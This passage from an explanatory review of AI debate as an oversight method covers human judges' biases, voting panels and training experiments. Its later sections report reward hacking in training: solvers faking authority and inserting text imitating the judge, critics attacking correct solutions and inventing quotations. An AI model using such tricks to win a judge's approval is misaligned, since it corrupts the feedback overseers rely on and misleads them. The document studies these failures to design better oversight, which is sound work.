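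The comparison between the protocols is flawed because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their initial answers were only about two points more accurate, but people chosen for careful reasoning may gain more from hearing arguments. The seven-point gain within the debates does not depend on this comparison, though it may be larger than it would be with less careful judges.

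### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

A judge can also have a prior belief about the AI itself. Someone overseeing a capable system usually knows that it tends to be right, and may know which answer it gave. Recchia and colleagues studied whether this knowledge leads to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what they already believe.

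In 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who could chat with an AI model answered hard multiple-choice questions better than people or the model did alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues looked at 399 of the attempts on factual questions and found the opposite of what this explanation would predict. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they were most often right when they sent none.

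Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the model's. This can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. The person knows 30 of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives about 65 right. The model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 79 right: the 30 that the person knows and 70% of the other 70. But the person has not caught any of the model's 21 mistakes on those 70 questions. Once the model also gets the person's 30 right, the person no longer improves the score.

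The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because people may also write more when a question is hard. On questions about long stories, which nobody could have known in advance, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy.

Their first experiment used questions that people would know little about. Each of 192 people answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers told them the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its initial answer was correct on three of the four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

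People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant overall. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answer. On the questions the model got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than the others (p < 0.001). If the arguments made no difference on the questions the model got right, the overall four-point gap would correspond to a gap of about 16 points on the questions it got wrong.

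The arguments seem to have helped by making people defer less to the model. People who read the arguments shifted towards the model's answer by an amount that would take someone from 50% to about 74% confidence in it, compared with 83% for people who had not read them. Trusting the model less can reduce accuracy when the model is usually right, and the probabilities given by those who had read both arguments were slightly less accurate overall.

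The benefit on the model's mistakes is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Across both groups, people were also right on only 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong (38%), which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it.

The second experiment gave people internet access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. The list also did not help on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. Experts thought only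 39% of the suggestions on those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After their research, people in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and one wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

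Finding no contradiction is a good reason to become a little more confident. Suppose an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 81%, and someone who exposes a wrong answer should lower theirs to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%, but in the experiment it rose.

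Either confirmation bias or misleading web pages would explain that. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and online sources on those 12 might mislead anyone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have some people research those questions without seeing the AI's answer first. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who worked on all 48 questions without the AI's help. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. With so few people, this shows only that GPT-4's answers had no obvious overall benefit.

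### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested more directly whether debate can correct a false belief, in 2026 experiments with 507 human judges. The debates covered ten developments in science and technology that many people know little about, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and mirror-image biological molecules. Judges first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges in each had chosen the false statement.

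Each judge then answered a more specific question. For example, one question about supersonic aircraft concerned American policy in the 1970s. The correct answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The wrong answer was that the country funded research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The judge then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and answered again.

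| Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The 16-point gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it raised the judges' accuracy from below chance to only slightly above it. With 92 judges, the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points, so the result is consistent with guessing. The judges who started with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but were still below chance.

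The low starting point was probably partly due to chance, since the other groups in the study all began between 50% and 52%. Two of those groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all 324 people who did so, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a margin of error of about five points. This larger sample is better evidence that debate leaves judges more accurate than guessing, and it suggests the gain is closer to ten points than to 16.

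The third row of the table shows whether judges learned something they could apply elsewhere. These judges read a debate on one question and then answered another about the same technology. After the debate on 1970s policy, for example, a judge might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The gain of about eight points was not significant. Some transfer would not be surprising, because the researchers told each debater to argue from the matching general statement. A judge convinced by the honest debater that supersonic airliners had existed could use that to answer the second question.

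The same instruction should have made the dishonest debater easier to beat. In the debate on American policy, the dishonest debater had to argue as if reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, while its opponent could point out that Concorde carried passengers from 1976. But the rules did not allow judges to look anything up, and the debaters had no verified quotations, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe. The final 58.6% is close to the 57% estimated from Bond and DePaulo's data for judges who pick the more honest-seeming of two speakers.

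Some of the errors may also be in the answer key. The researchers wrote the statements from published sources and did not have experts check them. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it is true depends on what one accepts as an organ.

The published percentages from the COVID-19 and technology experiments are detailed enough for readers to work out how many people changed their answers in each direction. The debate figures for Carro and colleagues' study cover all 324 people.

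| Experiment | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In the debates, judges who started with the wrong answer were two to three times as likely to switch as judges who started with the right one. Debate's advantage over consultancy came from misleading fewer of the judges who started out right. Neither experiment found that debate corrected more of those who started out wrong.

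If these rates applied to a group in which 90% were right at first, debate would reduce its accuracy to about 80%, for the same reason that the more popular side tends to lose votes in a public debate. Well-informed judges are probably harder to mislead than these rates imply, so the real loss would be smaller. But debate may still not improve the verdicts of an oversight team whose judges are already usually right.

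Confidence rose under both protocols. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly. In the debates that produced the 16-point gain, it rose from 58 to 68.

### Panels that vote

Using several judges might make up for the weakness of each one. Carro and colleagues compared ways of combining their answers:

- In majority voting, judges answer separately and the answer with more votes wins.
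- In confidence-weighted voting, they also answer separately, but each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence.
- In deliberation, they discuss the debate and then answer again. Some versions require them to agree on one answer.

Suppose one judge chooses the correct answer with a confidence of 90, and two choose the wrong answer with confidences of 40 and 35. The wrong answer wins a majority vote by two to one, but the correct answer wins by 90 to 75 if votes are weighted by confidence. If the confident judge had been wrong and the other two right, the same rule would have overturned a correct majority. Weighting therefore helps only if confident judges are more often right.

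In these experiments, more confident judges were more accurate. Accuracy after the debate was 61% across the judges in this analysis and 74% among those with a confidence of at least 75. In the detective debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

The researchers formed this study's panels after 216 people had answered separately, sorting them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Majority voting would have given the right answer in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Confidence weighting would have raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the 65.3% was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with human judges.

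Results under both rules improved by 19.4 points, and the final results differ by only two groups out of 72. They had little room to differ, because the judges' average confidence after the debate was 67.5. Two typical judges who agreed therefore had a combined weight of 135, while a lone dissenter could have at most 100.

If stated confidence were an accurate probability, this rule would give confident judges too little weight. The vote of a judge who is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for the chosen answer. If two judges who are each right 60% of the time choose the other answer, and their errors are independent, their votes together give odds of only 2.25 to 1 for it. The first judge's answer is more likely to be right, but it loses by 90 to 120 under the simple rule. In practice, judges with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, so their stated confidence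 was not an accurate probability.

The 19-point gain also makes voting look more helpful than it was. Among the 216 individuals, 43 went from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points. Majority voting enlarges such a gain because it moves accuracy away from 50% in both directions. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). Individual accuracy of 47% becomes 46%, and 60% becomes 65%. The gain is therefore 13 points for individuals but 19 for panels, partly because voting lowers the starting score. Comparing only the final scores is more useful, and shows that voting adds about five points in this example. It adds less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and larger panels can then lower accuracy.

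### Panels that deliberate

Deliberation did not make human judges more accurate. After reading the debate, 127 people joined small chat rooms for three to ten minutes, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion and was 62.2% after it. During the discussion, six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, while average confidence rose by five points.

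Discussion helped Trouche and colleagues' students far more, because anyone who had solved the logic puzzle could prove the answer to the rest. Nobody in these chat rooms could prove what American aviation policy was in the 1970s, and everyone had read the same debate, so they had little new information to share.

Carro and colleagues also ran panels made up entirely of AI judges, with more worrying results. In the uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one. After reading the debate, the copies discussed it and answered again. Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than those in the majority, and minority judges given the true belief changed theirs more often than those given the false one. In panels of three, 26% of minority judges given the true belief abandoned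 the correct answer, while 18% of those given the false belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%.

The researchers suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive in these discussions, or that the copies with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more strictly. The difference in the three-judge panels was not statistically significant. Panels that mixed several AI models showed the reverse pattern, with mistaken minorities giving way more often. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic profile, so we can't tell whether the models or the profiles caused the reversal.

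Requiring the uniform panels to agree seemed to lower accuracy further, from 49% to 44%, or 19 fewer correct panels out of 386. But about 16 panels failed to agree, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Much of the drop may therefore have come from panels that reached no verdict, rather than from panels whose discussion led them to a wrong one.

AI judges with assigned beliefs are a poor guide to people who hold those beliefs. Debate raised the accuracy of people with the false general belief from 20% to 44%, but the accuracy of a single Claude Sonnet 4 judge told to hold that belief fell from 13% to 8%. The judge was told to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and it may have given more weight to the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges profiles and beliefs copied from their human judges. After the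 same debates, the AI judges reached the same verdict as the people they were imitating only 66% of the time.

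## What happens when AI debaters are trained on judges' errors

A judge who is swayed by jargon in a single debate gives one wrong verdict, but the same weakness does more damage in training because the verdict is the debater's reward. Training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever it did in the debates it won, whether it won by being right or by exploiting the judge's errors. Carro and colleagues call learning to exploit those errors "judge hacking".

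A style of speech that gives even a small advantage can spread quickly in training. Suppose a model debates copies of itself, the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, and 1% of its speeches use a slanted style that raises the chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, the average shift in the detective debates. Suppose each round of training makes a style more or less common in proportion to how often it wins. The slanted style would then appear in half of all speeches after just under 30 rounds, and in 99% after a little over 50. Real training algorithms follow more complicated rules, and nobody has shown that these slants would emerge on their own. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the researchers told the models to use them.

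### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some judging errors are random. One judge misreads a sentence, another loses concentration, and their mistakes favour different sides. A systematic error recurs in the same direction, so averaging over more judges doesn't remove it.

Suppose each judge is right 58% of the time, about as often as people were after Carro and colleagues' debates. If the judges decide independently and every question is equally hard, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 95% of the time, because on average 58.6 of them will vote correctly and only 51 need to. Now suppose the dishonest debater uses a slant that takes 8.6 percentage points from the honest side. Each judge will then be right 49.4% of the time, and the majority will be right about 45% of the time.

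| Who uses the slant | Each judge is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 58.0% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Only the dishonest debater | 49.4% | 45% | 35% |
| Only the honest debater | 66.6% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Both debaters | 58.0% | 95% | Over 99% |

Individual accuracy falls by less than nine points, but the panel's majority, which had nearly always been right, is now wrong more often than not. A larger panel would then be even less accurate, and with 10,001 judges the majority would be right only about 12% of the time.

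If both debaters use the slant and it helps them equally, accuracy returns to 58%. Training then rewards being right again, because the honest debater wins 16 percentage points more often than the dishonest one. But training also keeps the slant on both sides, because a debater who dropped it would win 8.6 points less often, and the slant takes up space that could have gone to evidence. The slant may also help one side more than the other. If it adds 12 points to a false case and only three to a true one, judges will be right 49% of the time even when both debaters use it.

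Training on many debates is like using a large panel of judges, because random errors in the verdicts tend to cancel out while systematic ones accumulate. A judge who is right 58% of the time can therefore be useful for training if the errors are random. But a judge could have the same average by being right 80% of the time on 60% of the questions and 25% of the time on the rest. A very large panel of such judges would be right on only 60% of the questions, and training would reward the wrong answers on the other 40%.

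In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues summarise, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and predict that larger juries will not help if their members share a bias. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy did not differ significantly between their own panels of three and seven AI judges, which fits this prediction. But the result is weak support because they had given most members of half the panels a false belief, so a larger panel was no more likely to have a well-informed majority.

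### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

A larger panel can't correct a mistake that its members share, so a debate has to avoid depending on the questions that people get wrong, but nobody knows which questions those are. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes a way to avoid them without knowing which they are. It assumes that a person answers at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly.

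In the proposed debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. They break the dispute into smaller questions and put some of these to a human. Only Bob may mark a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human's answer with any other.

If Alice's case depends on questions that people get wrong, Bob can mark them and put in the right answers. But he can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100. If Alice defends a true statement that depends on a single human answer, she will lose, because Bob will mark that question. To win, she needs a case that no choice of 100 questions can defeat, such as 101 lines of evidence that each prove the point and share no questions.

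Wei Dai, commenting on the post, argued that this could be too strict because the questions relevant to any one dispute are usually a tiny fraction of the total. If only 60 of the 10,000 concern whether a drug is safe, Bob can mark all 60 and defeat every argument for the drug. Dai also asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could check some of them. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. That second method would set ε by what still lets the system make progress, which may be well below the rate at which people are actually wrong.

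It also matters which questions ε refers to. A person might be wrong about 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but a debater trained to win could steer nearly every debate to that 1%. The judge's error rate would then approach 100% even though the original estimate was correct. Developers could instead record the questions that trained debaters ask and measure errors on those. But they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those questions, which may look nothing like ordinary ones.

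The list of questions Bob marks would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether it would mark each question as it comes up. This resembles the cross-examination in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions would show whether it marks too many. But the copy would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance, which Irving says could be very hard. The proposal is still theoretical.

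Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a related effect in AI systems that do research for human reviewers. Training a system on reviewers' approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%, for a total of 110 out of 200, or 55%. If training removes the mistakes they caught, ten obvious and 80 subtle ones remain. At the same rates, reviewers will catch only 25 of these 90, or 28%. The system makes fewer mistakes than before, but reviewers miss a larger share of them than their accuracy before training would suggest.

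### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when the judge answers every question correctly. In Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, neither debater knows which of the many steps is false, so the honest debater cannot point the judge to it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate training could make an AI system safe. One of its four main claims is that a system performing well in debates must be mostly honest. Either judge hacking or obfuscated arguments would undermine that claim. UK AISI's summary of the argument lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

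Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is meant to let a debater cast doubt on an argument without finding the flaw in it. One debater breaks a claim into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. If the second debater gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound.

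The same example shows why the method needs further assumptions. If each step had a 99.99% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 90% chance, and a judge could hardly tell 99.9% from 99.99%. Irving lists "stability" among the protocol's requirements, which means roughly that such small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The first debater must also know how to answer questions about its own claims correctly. Irving thinks most scalable oversight experiments since the original debate paper have been too small or too limited to detect obfuscated arguments. Good results in those experiments are therefore little evidence that the problem is rare.

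### When a critic protected the judge

Several teams have now trained AI systems on judges' verdicts, always with an AI as the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories. The newer experiments let a model choose its own answer and check whether its answers improve. This is closer to how developers would use debate.

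Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The model acted as both the solver, which wrote a solution to a problem, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller model, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

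The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. They compared debate with training in which the judge read the solution without a critic, and with training that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
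| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to sound authoritative, to claim that problems were flawed, and to add commentary that imitated the judge or critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training. The judge was the same model throughout, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

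With a critic, the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. The gain in peak accuracy was only two points, or 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The steadiness after the peak matters more, because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

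A further test suggests that the judge's errors were systematic. The researchers repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems and found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many problems, whereas each problem may need its own mathematics. If so, a few debates in which a trick works could teach a model to use it in many others.

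When the judge chose the better of two solutions without reading criticism of either, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than before. The benefit of debate in this experiment therefore seems to have come from the criticism rather than from comparing two answers.

### How critics exploited the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques above a set length, and tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless such restrictions are in place. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

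The researchers then made the judge weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts got worse faster, and the critic began bluffing, including by inventing quotations. When the solver could reply to the critic, accuracy returned almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

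Instructions made little difference to what the model eventually did. In the main experiment, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but it learned to attack nearly everything because attacks earned more reward. In another test, the solver was told to give wrong answers, but the rewards in training brought it back to roughly its usual peak accuracy.

The researchers also trained a critic with the correct answers, to see how well it could do. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. This is a problem for the hope that better debaters will make judges more accurate, because a critic can recognize a wrong answer and still fail to convince the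 judge.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, saw more severe judge hacking. They also trained one model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems. In the longer version of their debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, the proposer replied, and the critic responded again. With a much smaller model as the judge, the proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on correct answers.

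Meanwhile the judge got much worse. After about 50 training steps, it rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge also got worse, but more slowly. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and rewarded it for every rejection, even when the solution was correct.

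The solutions could improve while the verdicts got worse because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem, and it favours correct attempts as long as they receive more reward than wrong ones. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and later accepts 20% and 5%. If 80% of solutions are correct, the share of correct verdicts falls from 80% to 35%. But correct solutions are still more likely to be accepted, though the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 15, so training continues to favour them. A judge who becomes harsher on correct and wrong solutions alike can therefore still be useful, up to a point. If the critic won every debate, all solutions would receive the same reward and training would no longer favour correct ones. That may be why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' trials without a word limit.

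In a blog post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic can act like a lawyer who makes the strongest case available. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still count the critic's shouting and exaggeration as a serious weakness of their results. Their argument wouldn't help anyone who wants to rely on the verdicts, for example to decide whether an answer is safe to use.

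### Why the two experiments differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Problems | Hard, with room to improve | Easier, and largely solved at the start |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens (word fragments) |
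| Last word | Critic, or solver in the three-turn version | Critic |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

The two results are more similar than you would expect from the titles. In both experiments, the solutions improved and the critic learned to exaggerate. Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems explains much of the difference. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning, whereas the DeepMind model still had mathematics to learn.

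The limit on the critic is at least as likely a reason, since removing it made the DeepMind judge fail too. The smaller judge probably also contributed, given how quickly the weakened DeepMind judge got worse. We can't say how much each difference matters because the experiments differed in all these ways at once. Wells and colleagues also ran each version of their experiment only once, so some of their results may be due to chance.

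The critic may not need training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain. If an untrained critic were enough, developers could avoid teaching one to exploit the judge. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic worked no better than having none. Picking the best of ten or 20 attempts optimizes against the judge much less than a long training run does, so a fixed critic may work only until the solver learns to get past it. Arcadia's main test also used just 28 questions.

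### What carries over to human judges

People could not judge every debate in a training run like these. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates per step, so a run of 100 steps has 51,200 debates. At five minutes each, one person would need about 4,300 hours to judge them all, and a panel of 101 for every debate would take more than 430,000 person-hours. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI systems to do the judging, while people write the rules and audit the results. Wells and colleagues suggest training the AI judge to agree with human verdicts on a small sample of debates.

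Human errors would then enter training through the AI judge. Averaging over the sample could remove some of the random errors, but if most people in it prefer confident language, the AI judge will probably learn the same preference and apply it in all 51,200 debates. The debaters could also exploit errors that the AI judge makes and humans don't, so the training signal could be inaccurate even if the human judges were accurate.

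Some of the tricks in these experiments would probably fail with people. Few readers would accept a proof because it contains a note written in the judge's voice. But the same process could produce tricks that work on people, since it needs only a judge that keeps making the same errors and a debater that can try many styles. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led to answers that were convincing but wrong. That training had no opposing debater, so the study doesn't show whether a critic would have kept the people judging the answers from being misled.

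Human judges can also learn from experience, unlike the judges in these experiments. Someone who has seen ten critics call correct solutions worthless may stop listening to the eleventh. That would weaken the trick, but it could also lead the judge to ignore a critic who is right. Most studies of human judges can't show this kind of learning because each person sees only one or a few debates.

Mathematics also makes the judge's task easier, because a critic's objection to a calculation is either valid or not, and a capable judge can often check it. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to spot on questions without a clear right answer, which is where developers would most need debate.

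Researchers could test the effect on people without training anything on their judgments. They could have debaters from the start and end of a training run debate the same questions with known answers, and randomly assign people to judge one version or the other. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 58% to 49.4% would take about 500 judges for each version. That is more than in any of the human experiments on AI debate described so far, but far fewer than a training run would need.

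## Protocol choices that limit the known biases

Designers of a debate protocol can't remove judges' biases, but they can decide what judges read, in what order, and what they gain by being right. Most experiments on AI debate included some safeguards of this kind, so their accuracy figures reflect the safeguards' effects. Researchers have seldom removed one safeguard at a time to measure how much it adds, so much of the evidence for them is indirect.

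### What judges see

When each judge reads a transcript alone, the speakers' looks and voices and the reactions of a crowd can't sway the verdict, and lie-detection experiments suggest that judges lose little accuracy this way. A transcript can still give clues, such as how long each speech took to write. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer, so their software showed the judge nothing new until both debaters had finished. A designer should also hide other judges' votes and the names of the AI models.

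Keeping an irrelevant influence away from judges seems safer than asking them to ignore it. In an experiment with American trial judges, a preposterous demand for $10 million at a settlement conference affected the damages they awarded. A court can avoid this by having one judge run the settlement conference and another decide the case. A transcript also keeps influences away from judges, but only those outside the text. The slants in the detective debates were in the text itself, and they swayed people who had only the text to judge by.

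Machine-checked quotations protect the judge from invented evidence. In the system Khan and colleagues used, a debater put tags around any words it claimed to be quoting. A program then searched the story for exactly those words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified.

Khan and colleagues tested this safeguard by removing it, but only with AI judges. The judges were less accurate when debaters had to argue without quotations, and most accurate when they saw only quotations. This suggests that the arguments around the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers kept the arguments because they make debates easier for people to read. Human judges might also do better with quotations alone, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

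An exact quotation can still mislead. If a story says "Nobody believed that the ship was safe", a debater can quote "the ship was safe" and the program will verify it. Showing the whole sentence would prevent this, but not the selective use of true facts. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Marking a quotation as unverified may also be too weak a warning. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even after the researchers told them not to, so deleting those quotations would be safer.

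Outside reading tests, there may be no single text to check against. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters could quote trusted sources, use simulators in mathematics and cite experimental data in physics. Someone would then have to decide which sources to trust, and that decision could introduce its own bias.

### Order, wording and length

Two safeguards limit bias from speaking order. With simultaneous turns, both debaters write each round without seeing the other's text for that round, so neither gains by replying second. With swapped positions, half of the judges see the honest debater's text first and half see it second, so a preference for either position helps both sides equally. Carro and colleagues used both safeguards in their experiments with human judges, turning 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

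Khan and colleagues found little position bias in human judges of debates, but more in people who saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges were much more biased than people. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict and just as confident in the opposite one after the answers switched places.

Swapping the order can't prevent it from determining individual verdicts, and simultaneous turns leave every claim in the final round unanswered. In the detective debates, a ban on new evidence in the last speeches solved part of this problem, but a debater could still reinterpret old evidence when it was too late for a reply.

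Neutral wording is meant to stop the question from favouring one answer. The simplest method is to show judges two answers of similar length and form and ask which is correct, instead of asking them to support or oppose a statement that may contain a negative. The Utrecht experiment suggests that a harsher verb makes little difference on average, so the larger danger is probably that judges misunderstand the question. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of the debates they got wrong, or about four debates.

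A designer can check for this by writing each question in two equivalent ways and giving each version to a random half of the judges. If the verdicts differ, at least one version is misleading. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* calls for experiments on how small changes in the input affect human oversight, and lists no earlier work on the question that the institute knows of. Even when the question is worded neutrally, debaters can still use ambiguous words in their speeches. Barnes and Christiano designed cross-examination to prevent this, but later human experiments such as Michael and colleagues' did not use it.

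Equal length limits stop one side from winning by writing more. When Khan and colleagues raised the target argument length from 100 words to 200 and then 300, the longer arguments won more often with an AI judge. In their main experiments, they therefore rejected drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. The detective debates gave only weak evidence that length sways human judges.

The same length limit can put the honest debater at a disadvantage, since the true answer may take more words to defend. More rounds would give that debater room to explain, if judges read them. A third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations.

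### Paying, selecting and training judges

Paying judges for correct verdicts gives them a reason to read carefully and to set aside the answer they would like to be true, but it doesn't remove the errors. The judges of the detective debates earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit, and the slants still swayed them. We don't know how much worse they would have done without the bonus.

A flat bonus gives judges no reason to report their confidence honestly, and a bonus that depends on confidence can still reward overstating it. Parrish and colleagues used such a bonus and calculated that claiming complete confidence paid best for anyone at least 70% likely to be right, so a judge who was 75% sure could expect to earn more by claiming to be certain. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used doesn't reward overstatement, but it didn't affect their judges' pay.

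A designer can pay judges for correct answers only on questions whose answers are known. Judges must be unable to tell these questions from the ones nobody can check, because otherwise they may save their effort for the questions that pay.

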